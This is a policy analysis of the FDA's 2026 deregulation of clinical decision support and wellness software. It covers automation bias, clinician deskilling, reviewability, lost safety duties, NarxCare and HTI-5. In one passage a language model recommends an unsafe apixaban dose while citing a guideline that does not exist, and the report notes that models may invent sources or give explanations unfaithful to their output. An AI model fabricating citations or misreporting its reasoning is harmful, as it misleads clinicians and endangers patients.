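Radiologists who saw a wrong diagnosis at the top of a ranked list agreed with it at least twice as often as those who saw a wrong diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five creates an illusion of completeness. Doctors may naturally ask what else it could be when they see one diagnosis, but may stop looking when they see five.

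If this result holds more widely, the FDA's old requirement protected poorly against automation bias, and dropping it may have done little harm. But the experiment has important limits. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and not always on the same ones. The researchers also counted any answer that matched GPT-4's as following it, even if the radiologist had made the same mistake independently. When they considered only the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across the formats, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

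The task also differed from those the January policy covers. Software that analyses scans remains regulated, and choosing a treatment differs from diagnosing a disease. No published trial appears to have tested the policy's central question by giving clinicians the same treatment advice, based on the same patient records, as either a single recommendation or a list. The FDA did not have that evidence when it began requiring a list in 2022, and it cites none for changing its position.

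A clear explanation can help a clinician find a mistake in AI advice, but it can also make the mistake more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using language models for second opinions, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. *AI Consilium* also cites a finding by Umerenkov and colleagues that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

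### An illustrative case

Software can make clinicians more accurate on average and still lead to wrong answers for some patients who would otherwise have avoided them. Suppose a clinician working alone is right for 80% of patients and a tool is right for 90%. Their mistakes are independent, so the tool is no more likely to fail on cases the clinician finds hard. The clinician accepts all the tool's correct advice and corrects 10% of its wrong advice.

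The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients if clinicians can correct the tool only when they would have found the right answer themselves.

| Without seeing each other's answer, who is right? | Patients | Right answers from the clinician alone | Right answers from the clinician with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Only the tool | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Only the clinician | 80 | 80 | 10 |
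| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 910 |

With the tool, accuracy rises from 80% to 91%. But 70 patients, or 7%, get a wrong answer when the clinician alone would have been right. Because 180 other patients benefit, a hospital that looked only at average accuracy would call the tool a success and might never notice these 70 errors.

The tool alone would be right for 900 patients here, and the clinician's checking adds only ten. Some trials have found something similar. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. But they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

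Better checking is valuable even when the tool is good. If the clinician corrected half of the tool's wrong advice instead of a tenth, 950 patients would get the right answer and the number harmed would fall from 70 to 30.

The tool's accuracy matters even more. If it were right for only 70% of patients and the clinician behaved the same way, 730 patients would get the right answer, fewer than the 800 without it. The tool would need to be right about 78% of the time to break even. This is a good argument for independent testing, because whether trusting the software helps or harms patients depends on its accuracy, which a clinician who sees one patient at a time cannot easily judge.

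*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects. In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, 110 (about 15%) changed from wrong to right and 23 (about 3%) from right to wrong.

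When these physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time, compared with one time in eight for the clinician in the illustration. They were also less willing than that clinician to accept good advice, switching to CORA's answer in only 64% of cases when they were wrong and it was right. Clinicians can trust software too little as well as too much, so a warning that makes them more suspicious could reduce the benefit they get from it.

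### Do clinicians lose skills?

Clinicians who no longer practise a task may be less able to recognise bad advice about it, and may perform worse when the software is unavailable. Most of the concern about this deskilling comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Some AI systems mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction,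 while doctors got used to the system.

Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards the rate was 22.4% among 648 patients, a relative fall of about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds of detection after exposure to AI. But Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, thought other differences between the patients probably remained (*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). Zhou also noted that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the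 bowel while withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of cancers found did not fall, although there were too few for a reliable comparison.

Other studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* covers 5,013 procedures by seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors. The inexperienced group's polyp detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used the AI. When they later worked without it, their rate was 36.3%, not significantly different from their starting rate. The researchers found no clear evidence of either deskilling or lasting improvement. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), which followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, also found no decline in detection without AI.

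Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore possible but unproven. Ranji mainly feared that some clinicians might never acquire their skills, and the Polish study also cannot test this because its doctors had learned theirs long before AI arrived. The inexperienced doctors in the larger study are a closer comparison, and their results are mildly reassuring, but watching live video for growths is very different from working out a diagnosis.

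Keeping software under FDA review would not necessarily prevent deskilling. Colonoscopy systems remain devices under the January guidance because they analyse images, but a device can pass review for accuracy and still weaken its users' skills. Hospitals could address deskilling more directly by having clinicians regularly work without the software and measuring their performance.

### Can anyone review a language model's reasoning?

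Even a diligent clinician may not be able to see why a language model recommended something. Xu (2026) argues in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* that these models fail the requirement for independent review in three ways.

- The real basis of a recommendation is a long calculation of which piece of text is likely to come next. Nobody can display this as a chain of reasoning that a clinician could follow. If the clinician asks the model for its reasons, it generates more text, which may not describe what actually produced the recommendation.
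- A model that cites sources may invent one, or may cite a real source that does not support its claim. The clinician can discover this only by opening the source.
- The model may present one recommendation confidently even if its calculations gave another option almost the same probability.

Xu, of Capital Medical University in Beijing, illustrates the danger with a fictional patient, an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function. A language model recommends the standard dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, and cites a guideline that does not exist. A busy doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed. The drug's prescribing information calls for half that dose if a patient meets at least two of three conditions, and this patient meets all three: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a blood creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL.

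The example also supports the best reply to Xu. The doctor could have discovered the mistake without seeing inside the model, by taking about a minute to compare three facts about the patient with the prescribing information. Doctors check a colleague's advice in much the same way, without knowing exactly how the colleague reached it.

The FDA's examples partly follow this approach. In one, software that lists treatments for kidney failure identifies the practice guidelines it uses and shows how the patient's information matches their criteria. A product that includes a language model could do the same, provided it quoted real guidelines accurately.

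The reply works less well for recommendations that go beyond established guidelines. If a model estimates a patient's heart attack risk at 12%, there may be no published rule that gives the same figure, and the clinician can't confirm it by looking at the inputs. The model's past performance on similar patients would be more informative than any explanation. Checking citations also doesn't reveal what the model left out. A recommendation may quote a guideline correctly but fail to account for an allergy recorded elsewhere in the patient's notes.

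Chanda and colleagues tested how well physicians use citations, and the results support both Xu and the reply. Citations were a useful guide to whether CORA's answer was correct. CORA was right on 93% of questions when most physicians judged that at least one citation supported its answer, and on 66% when they did not. But when CORA was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's answer, and in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported it.

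These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. The researchers also asked the physicians to judge every source, which many would not do in a normal clinic. But the result suggests that a clinician can check the evidence as the FDA intends and still become more confident in a wrong answer. A citation may support part of an answer without showing that the answer is right for the patient.

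The FDA has not said whether a language model's own explanation is enough to meet the fourth criterion. Its mammogram example fails that criterion partly because clinicians cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation. A language model can list some variables if prompted, but by Xu's argument, that list is not reliable evidence of what influenced the recommendation. A developer could get better evidence by changing one fact about the patient at a time and recording how the recommendation changes. This would not reveal the model's full reasoning, but it could show a clinician whether a recommended dose changes with kidney function when it should.

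Gary Weissman, who studies the regulation of clinical AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told STAT News that it was "unclear how generative AI systems fit into this framework" (*FDA Announces Sweeping Changes to Oversight of Wearables, AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). STAT noted that at least one of the FDA's examples, software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary and a recommended diagnosis, appears to describe generative AI. The FDA presents that software as meeting the requirement for independent review, so the agency seems to accept that some generative tools can meet it.

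## What protection is lost when a tool skips FDA review?

A clinician sees one patient at a time, so some software faults show up only when someone tests the product on many patients or compares reports from many hospitals. Device law requires manufacturers to do much of that work. A company that relies on the January policies may still do it, but the FDA does not intend to check whether it does.

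### The duties that fall away

In its wellness guidance, the FDA says it will not check whether qualifying products meet device requirements for registration and listing, premarket notification (the 510(k) route), labelling, manufacturing quality, or the reporting of injuries and malfunctions. Its enforcement discretion for single-recommendation software covers device requirements in general. None of the requirements listed above apply to non-device clinical decision support (CDS) software.

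An example shows how each duty protects patients. Suppose a program recommends one antibiotic for each patient. After an update, it stops reading allergies from records in one format and starts recommending penicillin for patients who are allergic to it.

| Duty | What the maker must do | How this could expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket review | Give the FDA evidence about the product before selling it | A reviewer may notice that the maker tested only one record format |
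| Quality rules | Test design changes, investigate complaints and correct the causes | Testing may catch the fault before release, and a complaint should start an investigation |
| Injury and malfunction reports | Tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Reports from several hospitals may reveal a pattern that each had taken for an isolated mistake |
| Registration and listing | Tell the FDA who makes the product and what it is | The agency can quickly find the maker and similar products |
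| Labelling | State what the product is for and how to use it safely | A hospital may learn that the software does not support its record format |

Premarket review would do little about this fault unless the update was large enough to need a new submission. It is more useful against faults present from the start, such as a dosing rule that the maker tested only on people with healthy kidneys. The quality and reporting rules cover the product's whole life, which matters for software that changes every few weeks.

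The FDA could have kept some of these protections. It already exempts some moderate-risk devices from premarket notification while keeping other controls, and the wellness guidance mentions one such type. The agency could have let single-recommendation software go on sale without a 510(k) submission but still required its makers to investigate complaints and report injuries. Developers would have kept most of the gain in speed. The FDA does not explain in the guidance why it chose the broader exemption.

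Without compulsory injury reports, the government may also struggle to notice when an exemption has become dangerous. The health secretary needs evidence that serious harm is likely before bringing excluded software back under device law. Congress requires a report every two years on the benefits and risks of excluded software. The FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) found more benefits than risks, based on interviews, published research, public comments and adverse event reports. That is mildly reassuring, but the evidence ends in July 2024, and makers of excluded software had no duty to report known injuries.

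The next report is due in December 2026. It does not have to cover software that gives a single recommendation, because the law requires a review only of software that Congress excluded, and the FDA says these tools do not meet one of the criteria for exclusion.

The FDA cautions that a wearable covered by the wellness policy has not necessarily "been shown to be safe and/or effective". The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees ordinary consumer goods, may not fill that gap, because the law generally excludes medical devices from its authority over such goods and a wellness wristband may still legally be a device. The commission has some powers over devices under other laws, and the FDA says it may consult the commission about which of them has jurisdiction. But the FDA does not plan to examine whether a low-risk wellness product is a device, so that question may not arise until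 something goes wrong.

### How patient-safety specialists responded

Katherine Goodman, an epidemiologist, and Daniel Morgan, a physician who studies AI, both work at the University of Maryland School of Medicine. Nine days after the announcement, they wrote in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026), an opinion article for STAT, that many generative AI tools could now reach clinics without the FDA's vetting. They were "cautiously enthusiastic" about AI's potential to give patients better advice and easier access to care, but they thought independent research now had to serve as the safety net.

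Goodman and Morgan's main concern about software that advises clinicians was the handoff, when the software passes information to a person. A chatbot might take a patient's history before an appointment and give the doctor a summary. A program that listens to the consultation might then suggest a diagnosis based on details the doctor no longer remembers. Hospitals already know that handoffs between staff are dangerous, and Goodman and Morgan cite an estimate that inadequate handoffs cause roughly 80% of adverse events. That estimate is for handoffs between people, and they accept that the best method may be different when software hands over to a doctor, so they want new studies.

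Goodman and Morgan want research that goes beyond the FDA's requirement for independent review and establishes how much information software should show, when and in what form. Too little information could hide a serious illness, while too much could bury the important detail or prompt unnecessary tests. They ask, for example, whether software should list many possible diagnoses or only the most likely ones until the doctor has ruled those out. The radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues tested part of that question and found that a list could mislead more than a single answer.

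They also worried about software that acts on its own and calls a doctor only for difficult cases. Such software has to identify the cases it can't handle, and they argued that AI is much worse at this than at passing medical exams. Developers can train a system to be more cautious, but without regulation they may have little reason to.

Some of the research needs only volunteers and made-up patient records, but large trials of real decisions and outcomes need money and company data. The proposal relies on companies to share those data voluntarily, which is its weakest part. A company whose product performs badly has the most reason to refuse, so the published studies could make the market look safer than it is. A product may also have changed by the time independent results appear. Independent research can establish which designs are generally safer, but it can't replace a check on each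 product.

ECRI (2026), a non-profit patient-safety organisation, asked for binding rules instead. In a statement for a House of Representatives hearing on 15 April, it pointed out that the FDA's recent guidance on decision support sets no enforceable transparency requirements. Clinicians who can't see how software works, or how well it performs for different patients, may be more prone to automation bias. ECRI also objected that makers of wellness devices do not have to report safety problems, so a fault may go unnoticed until it harms people.

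Scott Lucas, ECRI's vice president of device safety, said users often see "no visible distinction" between a clinically validated device and one that has had less scrutiny. ECRI wanted a public classification system to make the difference clear. It also asked Congress to expand oversight to cover the risk of inaccurate readings, as well as physical and electrical hazards, and to require testing across demographic groups. It gave the example of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and may be less accurate for some groups. Oversight of inaccurate readings would again address the concern that the FDA raised against WHOOP in 2025.

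The hearing concerned Representative Troy Balderson's *Digital Health Screeners Act of 2026*, which could make part of the January policy permanent. The bill would set special rules for wellness products and amend the law's third criterion for CDS software to mention a single recommendation. ECRI warned that wider exemptions for such tools could reduce oversight without ensuring that clinicians understand the advice.

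Two other organisations' statements to Congress predate the policy. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, testified at a September 2025 hearing on medical technology for older people (*Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2025). The National Health Council (2025) submitted a statement on AI in health care the same month and complained that none of the scheduled witnesses directly represented patients.

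### How much would review have caught?

If FDA review rarely finds faults, patients lose little protection when a tool skips it. Nobody appears to have measured how many wrong recommendations FDA reviewers prevent, but several studies describe the evidence behind AI devices that the agency has authorised.

The largest study, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), covers every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers looked for trial registrations in the FDA's summaries and searched for published results.

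| Evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Twenty-eight of the 34 trials mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect outcome. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34, and about three-quarters of the trials enrolled fewer than 500 people. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

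These figures are good evidence that FDA clearance does not show that a device improves patients' health. They are weaker evidence that review fails to catch wrong answers, because a company can often get 510(k) clearance by testing accuracy on stored scans, without a registered trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed companies' internal studies and unregistered research. They also did not compare AI devices with other devices, so the gap may be common to all medical devices.

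The FDA's public summaries often leave out basic details. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the agency cleared up to 2023. Fewer than half of the summaries gave a sample size, and the median among those that did was 300. Only 31 described the participants' demographics, and six reported a randomised trial. FDA reviewers may have seen more, since a summary is shorter than the company's submission. But a hospital deciding whether a product suits its patients has only the summary, unless the company supplies more.

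FDA review has also rarely included tests of how clinicians respond to the software. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* covers 717 radiology devices with public documents. Only 33 had prospective testing, which is planned before the data are collected, and 56 had testing that included a person using the software. If the FDA reviewed antibiotic software the same way, it might learn how often the advice was right but not how often doctors noticed when it was wrong.

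Most of these devices analyse images, so the January policy does not exempt them. Their reviews illustrate how the FDA assesses AI, but the agency might scrutinise software that works from ordinary patient records differently.

Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which 6% of 950 authorised AI devices had recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. If the fault behind a recall existed at clearance, premarket review missed it. But the recall also means that somebody found the problem and the maker acted on it, and the duties on complaints and reporting help to make that happen. An exempt product could have the same fault without appearing in any recall figures.

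Independent researchers sometimes find a tool's faults without the FDA's help. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had deployed. In an outside evaluation, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The January policy would not exempt a sepsis alarm, but the case shows how widely hospitals can adopt a tool before anyone publishes a test of how well it works.

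The evidence suggests that patients lose more protection when a manufacturer has no quality and reporting duties than when it skips the 510(k) submission. Premarket review of AI has often relied on limited studies, while complaints and injury reports can reveal faults that appear only in use.

### NarxCare, an influential score without review

NarxCare shows what can happen when software influences care without FDA review. Bamboo Health's product scores a patient's risk of opioid-related harm, using information such as how many doctors prescribed the drugs, how many pharmacies dispensed them and how high the doses were. More than 20 states have built it into the databases that doctors and pharmacists check before supplying controlled drugs.

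Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the score from technical documents that Bamboo Health released in 2023. They used California's prescription database, a national set of insurance claims and several kinds of model. Bamboo Health had reported a precision of 0.75, where precision is the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome. The rebuilt models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32.

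The gap does not prove that NarxCare is inaccurate, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it is. Bamboo Health trained NarxCare's model to predict overdose deaths. Wang and colleagues had no records of these deaths, so they predicted treatment for opioid addiction in one dataset and diagnoses of opioid-related harm in the other. They say these differences limit the comparison.

Precision also depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Suppose a score flags 80% of the people who will come to harm and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 10% of 10,000 people will come to harm, it flags 800 correctly and 450 wrongly, so its precision is 64%. If only 1% will come to harm, it flags 80 correctly and 495 wrongly, and its precision falls to 14%. A doctor who relies on the first figure when treating the second group would expect most flagged patients to come to harm, though most would not.

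Bamboo Health's own figures therefore need explaining. They imply that the model identified about 57% of the people who died. Its training data contained roughly one death for every 100 other patients. If the company measured precision on a similar mix, the model wrongly flagged only about 19 of every 9,900 people who did not die, which would be remarkably few for a score based mainly on prescription counts. The company may instead have measured precision on a mix with more deaths, or the model may use undisclosed inputs. Wang and colleagues also suggest possible data leakage, in which the data used to make a prediction includes information about the outcome. Outside researchers can't tell which explanation is right, but an FDA reviewer could have asked the company.

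Wang and colleagues say there are a growing number of reports of patients being refused pain treatment because of the scores, particularly in marginalised communities. They give no count, so the scale of the harm is unknown.

NarxCare was already in use without premarket review before the January policy, even though the FDA's 2022 guidance treated disease risk scores as device functions. It might not qualify for the new enforcement discretion, because the policy requires independent review and important parts of the score are secret. But that requirement protects patients only if the FDA enforces it, and the agency did not enforce its stricter 2022 guidance against NarxCare.

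### Who checks instead?

Hospitals are best placed to take over some of the checking because they choose which software to install and have records they could test it on. Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that each health system keep a list of approved AI tools, vet them against local standards and track their performance. A large teaching hospital could do this, but a small rural one might have nobody with the necessary skills. Having hundreds of hospitals repeat the same tests would also cost more than one good review.

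The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, nevertheless supports the single-recommendation policy. In *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026), a letter of 13 August, it said that decision support had improved quality, safety and efficiency, and that software advice is one of many inputs to a clinician's decision. It asked the FDA to make the policy permanent instead of leaving it as enforcement discretion. The FDA would probably have to change its reading of the third criterion to do that, unless Congress changed the law.

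The association was less happy with the wellness policy. It thought consumers could confuse wellness products with medical devices that show similar readings, and it suggested that the FDA work with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing, on labelling. It also wanted the FDA to clarify or remove the provision that lets a wearable suggest seeing a clinician, because the limits on what the notice can include leave a doctor with little to act on. Hospitals have a practical interest in this provision because their staff will have to see the patients worried by these notices.

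The association repeated its earlier advice on AI-enabled devices, asking for risk-based standards under which vendors and developers would measure performance after deployment. It said existing device rules do not fully cover bias, invented information and "model drift" (a change in performance over time). This is hard to reconcile with its other request, because if single-recommendation software became permanently exempt, the FDA would lose much of its power to require such measurement from the companies that make it.

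Employers and insurers also buy digital health products, often for thousands of people at once. Langer, Shaw and Glover (2026), in *Digital health tools and point solutions*, argue that the burden of judging wellness products often falls on these purchasers, who may lack the data or expertise. They describe ways in which a vendor's figures can mislead:

- A programme enrols people who had a heart attack last year and reports that their costs fell this year. Costs would usually fall anyway after such an expensive event.
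- A wellness app attracts people who already look after their health, and the vendor credits the app with their good results.
- One diabetes app lowers average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, from 8.0% to 7.8%, and a competitor lowers it to 7.9%. The first vendor advertises a 100% better improvement, although the difference between them is a tenth of a percentage point.

A purchaser can guard against these mistakes by asking for the underlying numbers and a fair comparison group. Individual consumers have less information. *Mobile applications for atrial fibrillation self-management* (Losos, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found five free apps that met its criteria for helping patients manage this irregular heart rhythm. The apps scored between 4.07 and 4.53 out of 5 on a standard quality scale, which covers design and ease of use as well as information. But no published trial had tested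 any of them, and some lacked important functions, such as stroke risk assessment. App stores do not verify clinical accuracy, so a polished app can look more trustworthy than its evidence justifies.

The FDA also withdrew guidance on the clinical evaluation of software that could have helped companies and buyers judge the evidence. The guidance, adopted from an international forum of regulators, covers whether the software's output has a sound scientific link to the patient's condition, whether the software processes its inputs correctly, and whether the output achieves its purpose in the patients who will use or receive it. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 6 January, the day of the other changes, while Sheppard Mullin dates it to 7 January. Akin Gump also reports that the FDA gave no reason. The guidance had not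 set any submission requirements, so withdrawing it removed no legal duty. The withdrawal is confusing, however, because the CDS guidance still links to the forum's version.

### Who pays when the software is wrong?

A patient harmed after a wrong recommendation can sue the clinician for malpractice. Courts generally consider whether the clinician met the standard of care for that situation, and following a computer's advice is not in itself a defence. A hospital may also be liable for its employees' mistakes or for choosing unsuitable software.

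The exemption could strengthen the maker's position against the clinician. If software designed to let clinicians independently review its advice gets something wrong, the maker can argue that it supplied everything needed to spot the error and that the clinician failed to check. The clinician might reply that the explanation was too long to read during an appointment or left out the important fact. A court would then have to decide whether the clinician could realistically have reviewed the advice, which the FDA never tested.

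The patient may also be able to sue the maker. Skipping FDA review does not necessarily expose a company to many more claims, because the usual form of review, 510(k), offers little protection from them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims over a device that came through 510(k). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices, of which 668 came through 510(k) and only three through premarket approval.

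Missing records could matter more, because a patient who sues has to show what the software recommended, why it was wrong and how the advice led to the injury. The FDA's quality rules require device makers to keep complaint files and records of design changes, which a patient's lawyers can seek in court. A company outside active regulation may have kept neither, and its software may have changed several times since the injury. Poor records could also hurt the company, since a jury might take them as a sign of carelessness.

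The threat of lawsuits gives companies and hospitals a reason to test software, but it works best when an injury is serious, happens quickly and is easy to trace. A patient who has a severe reaction minutes after receiving the wrong antibiotic may have a strong case. Someone whose wristband showed reassuring blood pressure readings for five years before a stroke would find it much harder to prove that the wristband was responsible.

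## How does the move fit the Trump administration's AI deregulation?

The FDA eased its rules while the White House was pressing federal agencies to remove obstacles to AI. STAT described the January announcement as "following through on the Trump administration's promises to deregulate artificial intelligence", as quoted in KFF Health News' press digest *FDA Introduces New Rules For Wearables And AI-Enabled Devices*. Ranji saw a "strongly pro-AI stance" in the FDA's guidance and two other health department documents from the same few weeks. Both descriptions match the direction of policy, but the main White House documents on AI did not order the FDA to make these changes, and the agency has since refused to go as far for software that reads medical images.

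### What the White House asked for

President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) on 23 January 2025. It made American "global AI dominance" official policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also required a review of everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 AI order, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind actions that conflicted with the new policy. The order does not name the FDA, and the review did not cover the guidance that the FDA later replaced, because the agency had issued those documents in 2019 and 2022, before Biden's order.

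The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 policy actions, but the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *US Administration Rolls Out ‘America’s AI Action Plan’* (2025), calls it "largely not self-executing". Agencies, and in some cases Congress, would have to act before anything changed.

Akin Gump's *Another Piece in the AI Policy Puzzle* quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which lists health care among the critical sectors "especially slow to adopt" AI. The White House attributed this to distrust, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. One of its proposed remedies, which mentions the FDA, was a regulatory sandbox where companies could quickly deploy and test AI tools if they committed to sharing data openly. The White House also planned to ask which regulations were hindering AI, and wanted the National Institute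 of Standards and Technology to help health care develop AI standards, according to Fierce Healthcare's *White House releases AI Action Plan, looks to speed adoption in healthcare*. Health AI leaders welcomed the plan but noted that it left out AI safety, patient consent and the role of key health regulators, MedCity News (2025) reported.

Companies in a sandbox supply evidence in return for early access, whereas the FDA's January policies don't require the companies that rely on them to give the agency any data.

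The FDA's TEMPO pilot is closer to the sandbox idea because the agency plans to select the devices and collect data on their use, two safeguards the January policies lack. Selection limits how many patients a faulty product can reach, and the FDA could notice the fault in the data, although a small pilot may miss rare problems.

The health department (HHS) issued its own request for ideas shortly before the FDA acted. HHS (2025) announced it on 19 December, and the Federal Register (2025) published the full text four days later. The department asked how it could use regulation, payment and research funding to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. Its ten questions also covered where AI tools had fallen short and what worried patients. The request did not assign the FDA any task. The FDA published its guidance without waiting for the answers, almost seven weeks before comments closed on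 23 February.

Two of the ten questions concern AI that is not a medical device. HHS asked what legal problems such software raises, including liability and privacy, and how best to evaluate it before and after deployment. HHS was therefore still seeking ways to evaluate unregulated clinical software two weeks before the FDA widened the range of software it does not plan to check.

The administration's policy explains the timing of the January 2026 changes better than their content. Software developers had been pressing the FDA since 2023 to allow software to give single recommendations. The FDA rejected their arguments in January 2025, the month the administration changed, and accepted some of them a year later under new leadership.

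### The end of the AI "model card"

HHS loosened a second set of rules for some of the same software through HTI-5, a regulation from its Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare programmes that promote health data exchange.

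Starting in January 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to give users 31 facts about it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that ONC called these the "AI model card" requirements. They covered the tool's intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, and who paid for it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

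ONC's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* explicitly presents the proposed rule as carrying out Executive Order 14192, on deregulation in general, and the president's mandate on AI leadership. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), also cites an order on regulations that restrict competition.

ONC finalised much less than it had proposed. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes 14 and revises seven. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, described the final rule as significantly scaled back. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reported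 that ONC had delayed its decisions on information blocking, the practice of obstructing access to health data.

ONC removed the model card, with its 31 disclosures, and the duty to manage risk, effective 28 December 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's critical essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of commenters opposed the change, and some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

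ONC can reasonably point to FDA oversight for a sepsis alarm, which the FDA still regulates as a device. That argument is weak for a risk score that uses ordinary patient records, because the FDA had announced ten months earlier that it would not enforce device rules against some of these scores. From 28 December, such a score can avoid both agencies' requirements.

Nonalgorithmic concludes that the discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum requirement for many tools. This is slightly overstated, because a maker that wants to stay outside FDA oversight must still enable independent review. The FDA also recommends disclosing much of what the model card contained, although it does not plan to check.

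*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the department's estimate that HTI-5 will save a total of $1.55 billion. This is the present value of savings of $108.1 million a year, starting in 2027 and continuing indefinitely, discounted at 7% a year. Dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives about $1.54 billion. The total covers every change in HTI-5, so removing the model card accounts for only part of it.

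The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for companies that make health record systems, welcomed several of the changes but was also glad that ONC had dropped some proposals that worried its members.

Hospitals can still ask for the same facts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 disclosures into purchase contracts, to request them again with each update, and to record how often staff override the software. Its example of why such records matter is WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to authorise treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers approved about 58% of the rest, which raised the total to 84%. These figures are public because Medicare kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain them.

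### The plan to halve the guidance

Makary's promise at CES to eliminate at least half of the FDA's digital health guidance documents also fits the administration's general policy of deregulation. Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal when they issue a new one, and it counts guidance as regulation. Agencies that want to issue new rules or guidance therefore have a reason to withdraw old ones.

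The FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software in the week of Makary's speech. On 20 March, *FDA signals largest digital health deregulation in a decade* (2026), from The Compliance Signal, a newsletter for health technology companies, still described the wider withdrawal of guidance as a plan. It noted that Makary's promised AI framework did not yet exist, so companies had looser old rules but no new ones to follow. It advised them to keep their compliance programmes, because rebuilding them might take months.

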